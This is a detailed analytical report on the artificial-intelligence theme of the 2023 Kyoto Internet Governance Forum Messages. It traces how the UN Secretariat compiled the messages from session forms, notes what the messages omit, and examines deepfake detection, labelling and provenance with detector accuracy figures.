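# The Kyoto IGF Messages on artificial intelligence and emerging technologies

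## The Internet Governance Forum and how the Kyoto messages were compiled

The Kyoto IGF Messages are the main outcome document of the 2023 Internet Governance Forum (IGF), held in Kyoto, Japan, from 8 to 12 October. The IGF is a yearly United Nations meeting where governments, companies, civil society groups, academics and engineers discuss internet policy without negotiating binding texts. The document gathers points from the forum's sessions into short bulleted statements, called messages, under eight themes. One theme, "Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies" (the AI theme), has 15 messages on subjects from international cooperation to the labelling of AI-generated content. UN staff selected and edited the messages, drawing on notes that session organisers had to submit within hours. How much weight a message deserves depends a good deal on this process, much of which can be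 reconstructed from working papers the IGF has published.

### The forum and the people who run it

The IGF began with the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit held in two parts (2003 and 2005), which asked the UN Secretary-General in its closing text to convene such a forum. The IGF has met every year since 2006, and Kyoto was its eighteenth meeting.

The UN Secretary-General still convenes the IGF. The IGF Secretariat, a small part of the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, handles the daily work, and the money comes from outside the regular UN budget, according to a presentation by the IGF (2023). A Multistakeholder Advisory Group, which had 40 members in 2023, develops the programme. The Secretary-General appoints its members from all the groups that attend. "Multistakeholder" means that governments, business, civil society, academia and the technical community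 take part together. Since 2022, a 15-member Leadership Panel has also worked on strategy and the forum's visibility. Its chair in Kyoto was Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols. The host government, in this case Japan, organises the high-level sessions with the UN.

Some of the IGF's work continues between its yearly meetings. The Policy Network on AI (PNAI), a working group that grew out of the 2022 forum and started in May 2023, does this work for AI. According to the IGF's summary report on Kyoto, the PNAI held seven open online meetings in its first five months, with about 60 people at each, and finished a first report, which it discussed at the Kyoto forum.

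### Generative AI and the size of the meeting

Junji Suzuki, the Japanese minister for internal affairs and communications, wrote in his foreword to the summary report that generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) "was a major topic at this meeting". This was largely due to timing. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the best known of these systems, at the end of November 2022, and Kyoto was the first annual forum planned after that. Japan also held the G7 presidency in 2023 and was using it to promote the Hiroshima AI Process, an effort to write rules for developers of advanced AI. Its prime minister attended the high-level session on AI in person.

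Interest in AI extended beyond the host. The Secretariat reviews the agendas of national and regional IGFs. Across 88 of their meetings in 2023, new and emerging technologies ranked second only to access and inclusion, and the governance and regulation of AI was the most prominent subject within that cluster. A year earlier, the leading topics had been cybersecurity and the workings of internet governance itself. But AI was one of several topics in Kyoto. *IGF 2023* (2023), the final report by the online digital policy observatory Digital Watch, places AI policy alongside data governance, the digital divide and the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy then in preparation. It also describes how the war that had just broken out in the Middle East brought disinformation and wartime cybersecurity into the debates.

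The IGF gives the size of the meeting as 355 sessions, 11,145 registrations and 6,279 people on site, with more than 3,000 online. These figures need some care, because the report disagrees with itself in several places:

- Li Junhua, the UN under-secretary-general responsible for the forum, wrote in his foreword that 11,145 people "actively participated". The overview a few pages later has the same number as registrations. Suzuki put attendance at more than 9,000, which fits the sum of the on-site and online figures, so 11,145 is almost certainly the number who signed up.
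- Li's foreword has participants from 175 countries, the overview 178. A later, designed edition of the report by the IGF corrects the foreword to 178, which also agrees with the report's statement that 92% of UN member states were represented. The phrase "actively participated" stayed.
- The itemised list of sessions (78 workshops, 58 open forums, 44 lightning talks and so on) adds up to 343. Twelve sessions are missing from the list, or the total is wrong.

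The private sector made up 37% of registrations for the Kyoto meeting, civil society 24%, governments 16% and the technical community 14%. By region, 57% came from Asia and the Pacific, as one would expect with a Japanese host, 8% from the African group and 7% from Latin America and the Caribbean. Several messages in the AI theme concern the Global South, the documents' collective name for developing countries. Africa and Latin America and the Caribbean, two regions usually associated with that name, together supplied about one registration in seven.

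### What the document looks like

The final text, which the IGF (2023) published as an annex to the summary report, opens with a page of overarching issues and a UN disclaimer. The eight themes follow: AI and emerging technologies, internet fragmentation, cybersecurity and online crime, data governance, the digital divide, international cooperation on digital governance, human rights, and the environment. AI comes first because the themes are in alphabetical order.

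Each theme begins with a few introductory paragraphs, followed by messages under subheadings. The AI theme has 15 messages, with three under "Global cooperation", five under "Governance", three under "Human rights and development" and four under "Generative AI". Some messages are a single sentence, and others are short paragraphs with several separate claims. The last one under "Generative AI" covers detection technology, its expected benefits, labelling and the need for interdisciplinary work in four sentences. No message in the AI theme names the session it came from. AI also appears outside its own theme, for instance in a cybersecurity message on the responsible use of machine learning.

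The IGF had already used this format in 2017, when it announced short, non-binding "Geneva messages" that drew on two high-level sessions and five main sessions (IGF, 2017). The IGF says on its outputs page that the Kyoto messages "synthesize the critical points" of more than 300 sessions, which were held over five days, many of them in parallel (IGF, 2023). An editor could attend the seven sessions used in 2017 but not all of those in Kyoto, so the Secretariat has to depend on what the organisers of each session choose to submit.

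### From proposals to published messages

The process started with the programme, for which organisers submitted over 800 session proposals. Each organiser chose one of the eight themes for their proposal. Each workshop proposal set out the policy questions the session would address, the speakers and the expected outcomes.

After a session, its organisers filled in a form on the IGF website. According to one workshop's page (IGF, 2023), "key takeaways" and a "call to action" were due two hours after the session ended. The key takeaways were short conclusions used in compiling the messages. The full session report was due on 26 October, two weeks after the forum closed.

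The compiled session reports from the IGF (2023) are uneven. A session on human rights law and the Global Digital Compact has a long report but no takeaways. A session on algorithmic transparency has no long report, but it has a takeaway, which is that the term is hard to define and "means different things to different people". Its call to action asks participants for feedback on the presentation, while other organisers used the call to action to make detailed demands of governments. The Secretariat had to produce one document from these reports, and it has published no criteria for what it included.

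The Secretariat then produced a draft. The *Draft IGF 2023 Summary* (IGF, 2023) is dated 12 October, the last day of the meeting, and describes the draft messages as already out for community review. It also places them under "five themes", although there were eight. The error may have been carried over from the previous year, when the IGF organised its messages under five themes (IGF, 2022). The public could comment until 31 October, according to *Internet Governance Forum Pivots to Global Digital Compact* (International Institute for Sustainable Development, 2023). The final report followed in January 2024. IGF Italia announced it on 10 January in *The final IGF 2023 Summary Report* (2024), and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, circulated it to one of its working groups two weeks later as *IGF 2023 Annual Meeting Summary Report* (2024).

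If the messages existed on 12 October, the full session reports cannot have been their main source, because organisers had another two weeks to write them. The page with the draft messages is undated, and the draft summary may have preceded it by a few days. Some organisers may also have filed early. But the consultation closed only five days after the reports were due, so on any plausible timing the editors worked mainly from the takeaways and calls to action, the transcripts the IGF made of every session, what Secretariat staff had heard, and the proposals from before the meeting. For sessions on the final day, even the takeaways would have arrived with only hours to spare at best.

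### What changed between the draft and the final text

The draft survives, with the public comments attached, as IGF's *Kyoto Messages* (2023). It shows signs of hurry, such as an introduction that places the sessions at "IGF 2003". The AI theme barely changed between the draft and the final text. The final version has 15 messages on the theme, one more than the draft, and the only other difference is one word in the introductory paragraphs, where generative AI had entered "citizen's" everyday lives in the draft and "people's" in the final version. The editors made similar changes elsewhere in the document, replacing "citizens" with "the general public" or "individuals".

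According to the new message, which appears under "Global cooperation", discussion of digital governance "should not be confined to experts" and should build on the experience of all people. It is the only one of the 15 that does not mention AI, and nobody who commented under the AI theme had asked for it. It would fit just as well under the theme on global digital governance and may have started as a contribution to that debate.

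The AI theme received seven comments, three of them duplicates. One commenter liked the sentence on labelling and wanted more concrete solutions of that kind. Another mostly restated the draft. The other two proposed wording. One wanted AI included in wider digital literacy efforts. The other wanted regulation of AI, especially of the material developers use for training, to rest on "evidence and careful impact assessment", with attention to the effects on research and education. Neither proposal made it into the final AI theme. Nobody caught an obvious error in the draft, and the final version still describes regulation as necessary for "effective AI government", which surely should be "governance".

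The cybersecurity theme changed a good deal after the consultation. Talita Dias and Bruna Martins dos Santos objected that two messages on "cyber norms" did not belong under internet fragmentation, and the IGF's final text puts them under cybersecurity. Dias also complained that the draft ignored the overlap between cybersecurity and cybercrime and left out attacks on critical infrastructure, including health care and nuclear sites, which had been the topic of her own session. The final version adds the overlap, health systems and energy networks, but does not mention nuclear sites. The edits match the requests so closely that the comments very probably caused them. Dias's complaint is also direct evidence about what was selected for the draft, because she had organised the session and looked for its substance there without finding it.

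Organisers should have delivered all the full session reports by the time the Secretariat settled the final text. Fourteen of the 15 AI messages in that text are word for word those of the October draft, so any influence those reports had on the AI messages must be in the one that the editors added.

### Workshop 57: one sentence from start to finish

The workshop whose form shows the deadlines is also the best example of how a message was compiled. Workshop 57, "Lights, Camera, Deception? Sides of Generative AI", was a 90-minute round table with five speakers on 10 October about deepfakes (convincing fake images, sound or video) and the commercial use of generative AI. The organisers had filed it under cybersecurity, with disinformation among its keywords, but part of its takeaways went into the AI theme's message on detecting AI-generated content.

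The table shows the published message beside wording from two stages of the workshop, a policy question from the proposal and a takeaway from the day of the session.

| | Policy question, before the session | Key takeaway, 10 October | Message in the AI theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| The means | "innovative interdisciplinary approaches and research" | "Innovative interdisciplinary approaches and research are needed" | "Innovative interdisciplinary approaches are needed to develop the necessary approaches" |
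| The object | "prevention, detection, verification and moderation of generative AI content" | the same four activities | "technologies that detect and identify AI-generated content" |
| The benefit | none given | "These efforts can help mitigate the risks associated with deep fakes and generative AI" | identical |

The sentence in the bottom row continues with a promise of "responsible data use" and a safer, more trustworthy digital environment, and all 28 of its words are the same in both texts. The spelling also carried over. "Deep fakes" is two words in both the takeaway and the message, but one word in the message just above it in the AI theme.

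The editor kept that sentence but changed the text around it, and so changed what "these efforts" means. In the takeaway, the phrase refers to interdisciplinary research on preventing, detecting, verifying and moderating AI-generated content. In the message, it refers only to developing detection technology, so the promised benefits now depend on a much narrower activity. The workshop's call to action, as the IGF records it, gives the change some support, since it expresses hope for "effective tools and strategies" against manipulated content. But the editing introduced a claim the organisers never made, that detection technology alone would make the digital environment more trustworthy.

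The rest of the workshop's opening sentence moved to the end of the message. Without the four activities, it became a call for approaches with which to develop approaches, which means very little. The sentence on labelling between the two parts has no counterpart in the workshop's takeaways and presumably came from another session.

A match of 28 words is about as strong as textual evidence of copying gets. The message is clearly the copy, because it came later and the workshop's phrasing goes back to its proposal. A session on the sustainability of news media submitted a takeaway on how unequal access to data can "limit the capacity of research, analysis and reporting" about digital platforms. A message in the human rights theme of the draft (which also exists as a plain copy without comments, IGF's *Kyoto Messages* (2023)) also repeats sixteen consecutive words of that takeaway. Another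 message in the same theme closely follows a second takeaway from the same session, on giving the communities most affected a place in digital policy debates. The Secretariat evidently built messages by taking sentences from the forms and trimming them. It did not keep to the organisers' choice of theme, so a list of the sessions filed under AI will miss some of the sources of the AI theme.

The form asked the organisers for takeaways, but nothing in it shows that the speakers or the audience approved them. In Workshop 57, there is reason to doubt that participants even discussed the point about AI-generated content. Both takeaways follow the policy questions in the proposal closely enough that someone could have drafted them before the session began. The full report covers the cost of connectivity in rural East Africa, a farming chatbot that failed because it could not understand the language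 of local farmers, data sharing in Kenya, a Tunisian law to support start-ups, and the shortage of engineers in Sub-Saharan Africa. It has nothing on detecting, verifying or moderating AI-generated content. A report of that length leaves things out, and a speaker may well have raised the subject. Still, the published record shows the sentence moving from a planning question to a takeaway to a UN document without any recorded debate. Because the messages do not name their sessions, a reader cannot distinguish a sentence like this one from a point raised in twenty sessions.

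## What the messages say about regulation, transparency, capacity building and cooperation

Eleven of the 15 messages in the AI theme fall outside the heading on generative AI. Most are so broad that few people at the forum would have objected to them. The table lists them in the order of the IGF's final text, with the action each one calls for, who should take it, and the strongest word in the request.

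| Heading | What should happen | Who should do it | Strongest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global cooperation | Draw on the views of all groups and regions, and balance expert groups with open dialogues | "We" | "need" |
| Global cooperation | Bring AI policy forums together, share best practices, and write AI policies in developing countries | Governments in the Global South, for the last part | "must" |
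| Global cooperation | Engage non-experts in digital governance | Nobody named | "should" |
| Governance | Respect human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, and make AI and AI policy through open processes | Nobody named | "should" |
| Governance | Move from principles to practice | "We" | "need" |
| Governance | Turn principles into measures that can adapt to local contexts | "Our efforts" | "should" |
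| Governance | Add regulation to standards and codes, clarify responsibilities and define safeguards | Nobody named | "urgent" |
| Governance | Strengthen oversight and track policies already in place | Nobody named | "essential" |
| Human rights and development | Respect human rights and the rule of law when innovating | Nobody named | "should" |
| Human rights and development | Use AI more ambitiously for the UN's development goals, without getting carried away | "We" | "need" |
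| Human rights and development | Involve diverse communities, build expertise and agree on terms | "We" | "crucial" |

The 11 messages give only one group, governments in the Global South, a task of its own. They assign none specifically to the companies that build AI or to the governments of the countries where most of those companies have their headquarters.

### Regulation

The message on regulation first calls standards, guidelines, self-assessment and codes of conduct "important", then says regulation is "also necessary", which at least rules out relying on voluntary measures alone. But it gives legislators little to work with, because it sets no duty for developers, gives no threshold at which a system needs closer scrutiny, and names no regulator. It also says that the responsibilities of "all parties in the AI development lifecycle" should be clarified, but not who should clarify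 them. These parties could include the suppliers of training data, the company that trains a model and another company that builds a product on it.

The format allows firmer demands, as messages under other themes show. The data governance theme calls on governments and regulators to write "comprehensive privacy regulations" for private surveillance in public spaces, and a message under the environment theme supports "penalties for non-compliance". The closest thing to a duty for AI developers is in the human rights theme, which says that companies have a responsibility to respect rights. This requires risk assessment, monitoring and due diligence when they design, develop or use digital technologies, including AI.

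The *Addis Ababa IGF Messages* (2022), from the previous year's forum, also went further on accountability. They called for oversight and enforcement, "with AI actors being held accountable for any damage caused". The Kyoto messages call only for clarity about who is accountable. This looks like a retreat, although a court or regulator needs to know who was responsible for what before it can hold anyone to account.

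### The Hiroshima AI Process

The Hiroshima AI Process is the only AI initiative named under the AI theme, although speakers at one workshop alone mentioned AI principles or rules from the EU, the Council of Europe, the African Union, UNESCO and a US standards agency, among others. The message names the government of Japan, the forum's host, as having started the process.

By 20 October 2023, the IGF had posted the draft messages online, including the one that praised "considerable progress" on global AI principles. On 30 October, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the two main texts of the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct. The IGF published the message unchanged in January 2024, so its call to move on from principles does not reflect the code.

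The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is "voluntary guidance" for developers of the most advanced systems. Its 11 actions cover subjects such as risk evaluation, information security, incident management and showing where content came from. The G7 leaders also told their ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of 2023 and to consult developing and emerging economies.

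The process has since added a reporting system, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy body whose members are mostly wealthy countries. Companies and other organisations fill in a public questionnaire on how they manage AI risks. The system opened in February 2025 and produced 25 reports that year, according to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026). In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version to attract smaller businesses, and more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it by then (OECD, 2026). Rendtorff-Smith and colleagues counted 31 reports from June to September. The OECD's next analysis will use reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

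This is a reasonable response to the Kyoto call to put principles into practice, but it is limited because reporting is voluntary and organisations describe their own conduct. The reports can still reveal gaps. Russo and Choi (2026) found in *Governing agentic AI* that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Twenty of the 26 described specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight described assessments that also cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach, and the process does not require the others to do the same.

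The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law. Ségerie and Salter (2026), in *Bridging frameworks*, report that 80% of the questions in the new OECD questionnaire concern matters that the Act or its code of practice also covers. Of these, 58% align strongly or partially with the EU requirements, which is a little under half of the whole questionnaire. They see this as convenient for companies, which can reuse evidence they have already prepared for the EU.

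Support for the Hiroshima AI Process has spread well beyond the G7. Its "Friends Group" of supporting governments had 66 members in March 2026, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026). Thirty-four of them attended that month's meeting in Tokyo, where the World Bank announced an academy to build AI skills in the Global South and elsewhere. The group also agreed on a voluntary action plan for the following year.

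### Flexible measures and Workshop 196

The message on adapting measures to local contexts very probably came from Workshop 196. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, ran the session, and its staff moderated it and wrote the report. The panel was more varied, with officials from Egypt, Japan, Switzerland and the United States, and speakers from the OECD, UNESCO, Microsoft, an engineers' association and a civil society group.

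The takeaway on the session's page, the IGF's *Evolving AI, evolving governance* (2023), is that policies should "operationalize globally shared values" and be "flexible enough to be adapted to local specificities and cultural contexts". In the published message, efforts to "operationalise globally shared values" should be flexible enough for measures to suit "diverse local and cultural contexts". The organisers had also wanted policies to be "comprehensive, inclusive, interoperable and enabling", but none of these adjectives appears in the message.

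One message in the AI theme calls for measures that every country adapts to its own circumstances, while another warns against "inconsistent policy approaches". These demands are hard to reconcile. The workshop's solution was interoperability, which would let countries have different rules as long as the rules worked together and rested on shared principles. The AI theme drops the word "interoperable" and doesn't explain how to meet both demands.

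The workshop's full report also praises industry self-regulation and voluntary commitments for their "agility and effectiveness", but gives no example of a commitment that worked. This praise appears in neither the workshop's takeaway nor the AI theme. It still changes how the message reads, because "flexible" in a business organisation's report can mean less demanding rules for companies, while the message is about respect for cultural differences.

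Flexibility is more than a business idea, though. The 2022 messages already included a call for AI standards that were "sufficiently flexible for application in diverse contexts". Nobuhisa Nishigata, a Japanese official, made a similar case at another Kyoto session, arguing that governments need room to fit their approach to their own needs.

### Transparency

The word "transparent" appears once in the AI theme, in the message on human rights and democratic values. That message calls for the process of developing AI technologies, policies or regulation to be transparent and inclusive. A government could meet the part on policy by publishing its drafts and holding consultations. The requirement for companies is less clear, since a "transparent" development process might mean anything from publishing a blog post to giving open access to training data.

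The introduction to the human rights theme lists "auditable" among the qualities AI should have, meaning that someone other than the developer could examine how a system works or what it has done. This is not one of the messages, and the introduction does not specify who would do the auditing or what access they would need.

The AI theme includes no call for developers to publish information about particular models, such as what data they used, how they tested a model, what it can do or what has gone wrong with it. A message in the human rights theme favours "greater transparency on the part of businesses", but its purpose is to help policymakers understand internet technologies and business models. A message in the Addis Ababa text came closer by calling transparency "in the operation and reporting of algorithmic systems" essential for human rights.

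The IGF's compiled session reports include a useful suggestion from the organisers of a Kyoto session on algorithmic transparency, who concluded that the problem is mostly one of deciding "what information you actually want". The AI theme does not address that question. The Hiroshima questionnaire partly does, since one of its seven parts is about transparency reporting.

### Capacity building

The AI theme covers capacity building in one sentence, "We need to build relevant technical, social and legal expertise", and part of another, which lists "digital literacy" with connectivity and cybersecurity as a building block for AI policy in the Global South. The theme does not specify who should learn what, or who would pay.

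The sessions were more specific. The main session on AI was a plenary whose speakers included representatives of OpenAI and the US State Department. Its report, the IGF's *IGF 2023 Main Session on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), says private organisations should invest in educating their staff about the risks and benefits of AI. Workshop 196 called for policymakers to learn how AI works and how it affects society.

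The IGF's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records the largest proposal, the PNAI session's call for a global AI literacy initiative open to all groups in society, "including children". A fuller version describes the initiative as a joint public and private effort. Maikki Sipinen, speaking for the network, said its report recommended teaching AI and data governance in educational institutions and training civil servants. Jean-François Bonbhel, who advises the Congolese regulator, described a programme in his country for children aged 6 to 17. These summaries of the speakers' remarks need a little caution because the session's rapporteurs generated them with the help of a Digital Watch reporting tool.

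The messages do not include the literacy initiative, and the phrase "AI literacy" appears nowhere in the AI theme. The deadline is unlikely to be the reason, since the session ended on the morning of 11 October, a day before the forum closed, and its call to action was due two hours later. The idea was already familiar to the IGF, whose 2022 messages had called for "policies for AI literacy" and for language resources for minority languages.

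### Cooperation and the Global South

The first message on global cooperation contrasts high-level dialogues and "curated expert groups" on AI with dialogues "open to all". The editors may have had particular events in mind. The IGF's consultation draft, *The Policy Network on AI (PNAI) draft report* (2023), mentions the UN Secretary-General's plans for high-level work on options for global AI governance. The British government also held its AI Safety Summit less than three weeks after the forum.

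The message accepts the expert groups but calls for something to balance them. It does not explain what balance would involve, for example whether an expert group should have to respond to points raised in an open meeting. The IGF has an interest in the answer because it is itself an open dialogue, as is the PNAI, whose first report notes that anyone can participate (Cassa and Fanni, 2023). At the PNAI session, Xing Li of Tsinghua University suggested a more practical model, which was to learn from the bodies that run parts of the internet, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards. The task force is open to anyone and also makes decisions, which an open dialogue usually does not.

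The Kyoto IGF Messages acknowledge in the introduction to the AI theme that most AI policy discussion is "focused in and on the Global North". To remedy this, they say that best practices must include perspectives from the Global South and that governments there need to give more attention to safe and responsible AI.

Several speakers at the PNAI session attributed much of the problem to relations between richer and poorer countries. Sarayu Natarajan, who founded a research institute in India, described workers in the Global South labelling data for AI systems under categories that Western companies had chosen. Shamira Ahmed of the Data Economy Policy Hub wanted AI governance to address historical injustices and imbalances of power. José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira, from a Brazilian research group, suggested that developing countries could press their interests through the G20 and BRICS,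 a group of large emerging economies. By contrast, the only government shortcoming in the published message is a lack of attention in the South.

### Binding standards and the United Nations

The most ambitious proposal on AI governance appears under the cybersecurity theme rather than the AI theme, and does not mention AI. The proposal is that the United Nations "could do more" to analyse standards and regulations for emerging technologies and to provide a platform for discussing common principles. This could help establish institutions to turn principles into "binding standards and regulations".

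The main session on AI had nearly the same text in its advance description. Both passages go through the same steps in the same order, from looking at standards and regulations to sharing knowledge, providing a platform and developing common principles. They also share a run of 11 words about having "the right institutions in place". The changes all make the text weaker or broader:

- In the description, the work is "necessary". In the message, the UN "could do more".
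- The description is about principles for "the AI we want", the message about principles for "emerging technologies".
- The description's aim is to "ensure" that the institutions exist. In the message, the work "could help to ensure" it.

The description also favoured a binding agreement and enforceable laws on AI, neither of which appears in the AI theme. The theme also leaves out the description's policy question about whether the IGF could act as the intermediary in creating a global framework and equip organisations to monitor compliance.

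The 2022 messages are not an obvious source of the overlap. The description quotes them, but only on the need for "effective participation from all countries" in setting global standards. The final Addis Ababa text has no passage on a UN platform for common principles or on institutions for binding rules. It observes only that existing AI norms are mostly "soft laws rather than binding principles". Its proposal for the UN to promote standards is about cybersecurity. The 2022 main session on AI is not an obvious source either. Its description, the IGF's *Addressing Advanced Technologies, Including AI* (2022), raises the possibility of common principles for assessing risk but does not mention making them binding.

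The 2023 description is therefore the most likely source, either directly or through a session that reused its wording. The main session's takeaways covered inclusivity, standards and certification, and adaptive governance, and its report contains no call for binding rules. As with Workshop 57, the wording seems to come from planning material, and the published record does not show that anyone discussed it in the session.

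### What the AI theme leaves out

The theme's title includes emerging technologies, but AI is the only technology its messages name. The message on human rights and democratic values mentions "other emerging technologies" only in passing. The equivalent part of the Addis Ababa text named robotics, virtual reality and the Internet of Things (everyday devices with network connections), and included a call for ethical assessment of software that recognises emotions.

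The messages under the AI theme also do not specifically cover severe misuse, loss of human control over AI, military AI or the work of labelling data. The reports of Workshop 196, the main session and the PNAI session suggest that these subjects were left out at different stages.

None of the three session reports mentions loss of control. This is a step back from 2022, when the IGF's messages called "ongoing human control" essential to prevent "undesired or uncontrolled" outcomes. In the Kyoto document, human control still appears as a principle for using AI in cybersecurity. The three reports do not mention military AI either, although the consultation draft of the PNAI's report had noted that the UN Security Council discussed AI as a threat to peace for the first time in July 2023. Kyoto had more than 300 sessions, so others may well have covered both topics.

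At the PNAI session, Owen Larter of Microsoft argued for making AI widely accessible without releasing the weights of sensitive models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because people could misuse them. Withholding the weights is contested because it also limits what outside researchers can study, and Larter himself called open-source development essential for understanding AI. The messages take no position on this. Laranjeira de Pereira also said that biometric surveillance in Brazil was automating racism in the criminal justice system. The human rights theme mentions surveillance as a risk of AI, but not the biometric systems or racism he described.

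Data labelling was the most clearly discussed of the four subjects. Natarajan spoke about who does the work and who sets the categories, and she also called for just working conditions as AI changes employment. But the session's own takeaways don't mention labelling. They contain a more general call for accountability "across the AI value chain", so an editor working from them would not have known that labelling had come up.

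## What the messages say about generative AI

The last four messages in the AI theme are about generative AI, and two of them are very general. One credits the technology with improving efficiency and accelerating innovation and calls for attention to its effects on human rights and democratic institutions, but doesn't name a specific right or institution. Another asks policymakers to consult vulnerable groups "that interact with generative AI". Read literally, this leaves out people who never use the technology but are harmed by it, such as those whose faces others put into sexual images.

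A third message calls on all stakeholder groups to "protect and preserve truth" against false information, including deepfakes, especially around elections. The last and most practical message, part of which came from Workshop 57's form, supports labelling AI-generated content and calls for faster development of technology to detect it. It rests on the claims that detection can help reduce the risks of deepfakes and that labels will help consumers make "more informed decisions and choices". Research from 2025 and 2026 gives both claims only limited support. Detectors still miss many of the fakes that circulate online, and labels make people warier of AI images without helping them tell true claims from false ones.

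### The high-level session of 9 October

Much of the wording seems to come from the high-level session on AI. The IGF states in its summary report that the messages include the main takeaways from the high-level sessions. The captions, published as *Opening Session* (Internet Governance Forum, 2023) with a warning that they may contain errors, have close matches for three of the four messages:

- Denise Wong, of Singapore's media regulator, said labelling would "allow consumers of content to make more informed decisions and choices". The message has the same words without "of content".
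- Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, described disinformation spreading "to obscure and to change reality". In the message, it can "obscure or change perceived reality". Ressa was talking about social media, and the editors applied the phrase to generative AI.
- Fumio Kishida, Japan's prime minister, spoke of improved efficiency and faster innovation. In the official translation of his speech, *Internet Governance Forum 2023* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2023), these are things people expect of generative AI. In the message, the technology "has shown" that it can deliver them.

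Wong probably also supplied part of the message on regulation. She wanted to clarify the responsibilities of "all parties in the model development lifecycle" and the safeguards each should put in place, which is very close to the published text. The message leaves out her proposals that policymakers and industry jointly write a framework of shared responsibility, and that developers provide standard information on how they built and tested a model, what type of data they used and where its performance was limited.

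The official summary, *IGF 2023 High Level Session V on Artificial Intelligence* (Internet Governance Forum, 2023), mentions clarifying responsibilities but does not mention disinformation, elections or labels. The messages' editors therefore probably worked from the captions or notes taken by someone in the room.

The speakers broadly agreed about the danger of generative AI. Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen of the OECD saw "a real risk of false and misleading content" that would threaten democratic values and social cohesion. Ressa and Nezar Patria, Indonesia's vice minister for communications, both pointed to the elections due in 2024. Nick Clegg of Meta wanted common standards for tracing and detecting AI-generated images and video, but not text, before those elections. Kent Walker of Google described SynthID, which embeds a watermark in an image's pixels, and a new policy on disclosing the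 use of generative AI in misleading election advertisements. He also warned that something can be "authenticated and still false".

Most of the remedies they proposed involved recording where content comes from. Kishida wanted technology that confirms who originated information, the Japanese minister Junji Suzuki mentioned digital watermarks, and Jun Murai of Keio University described a Japanese industry project to identify the sources of web pages. The AI theme does not mention recording origins, unless the editors meant "identify" in the message on detection to cover it.

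### Misinformation, disinformation and synthetic content

The AI theme uses the terms misinformation and disinformation without defining them, but the IGF's final text defines both under human rights. Misinformation is false or inaccurate information that people pass on without meaning to mislead, while disinformation is content that someone has faked on purpose to deceive others. A fake photograph can therefore be disinformation when its maker posts it and misinformation when someone who believes it shares it.

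The definition of synthetic content, "media manipulated from its original meaning or appearance for whatever purpose", is less useful. It doesn't fit an image that an AI system generates from scratch, which has no original to manipulate, but it could cover a genuine photograph with a false caption, because the photograph's meaning has changed. AI detectors would not flag that photograph, and an AI label would not apply to it.

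The human rights theme also calls for "more empirical research" on the risks that disinformation poses to political activity and democracy, and expresses doubt that governments will agree on how to respond. *IGF 2023 Networking Session #153 Generative AI and Synthetic Realities* (Internet Governance Forum, 2023), which reports on a session held on the last afternoon in Kyoto, similarly lists "further investigation" into how people interact with generative AI among its takeaways. The AI theme contains no call for research of this kind.

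Some evidence on political effects has appeared since. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), a news article on a study in *Communication Research*, reports that deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted, even among viewers who suspected a fake, and that fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. These effects on viewers' opinions do not show that a deepfake has changed the result of an election.

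### Three techniques in one message

The message on detection presents detecting and labelling AI-generated content as parts of one effort, but they are separate techniques. Recording the origin of content is a third technique.

A detector scores a finished image by looking for traces that AI generation leaves in the pixels, and flags the image as AI-made if the score is above a chosen threshold. This works without any cooperation from the person who made the image. But a detector trained on the output of existing generators may fail on a new one, and compression or deliberate changes to the image can hide the traces.

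Provenance technology records the origin of content when someone creates it. One method is signed metadata, a record attached to the file that lists the tool, the author and later edits, with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports that Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn have adopted C2PA, a standard for such records. The record is easy to lose, because a screenshot does not copy it and some platforms strip it from files. A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the image. Walker said SynthID's watermark survives when someone turns the image upside down or changes its colours. However, not all generators add watermarks, so an image without one is not necessarily real.

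The label that viewers see has to be based on information from a detector, a provenance record or the person posting the content. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that most large platforms relied mainly on the people posting, but someone who intends to deceive has no reason to describe the content honestly. Even from a correct label, viewers learn only how an image was made, not whether the claim that comes with it is true.

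### How well detectors work

When AI images are rare, even a good detector can produce more false alarms than correct flags. If 200 of 10,000 images are AI-made, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones will flag 190 AI images and 490 real ones, so only about 28% of its flags will be right. If half the images were AI-made, 95% of its flags would be right. A single accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a platform that doesn't know how many of its images are AI-made.

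Most detectors that people can use are worse than the one in this example. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The table applies the rates measured for four of these detectors to the same 10,000 images, of which 200 are AI-made.

| Detector | AI images caught | Real images wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
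|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 5% | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60% | 1.6% | 120 | 154 | 44% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57% | 3.1% | 115 | 307 | 27% |
| B-Free | 36% | 3.1% | 73 | 307 | 19% |
| FakeVLM | 67% | 50% | 133 | 4,854 | 3% |

Gemini-3.8-Flash had the best overall result in the test, but here it would miss 80 of the 200 AI images, and most of the images it flagged would be real. FakeVLM caught the most AI images of the 24 detectors, but it also flagged half of the real photographs.

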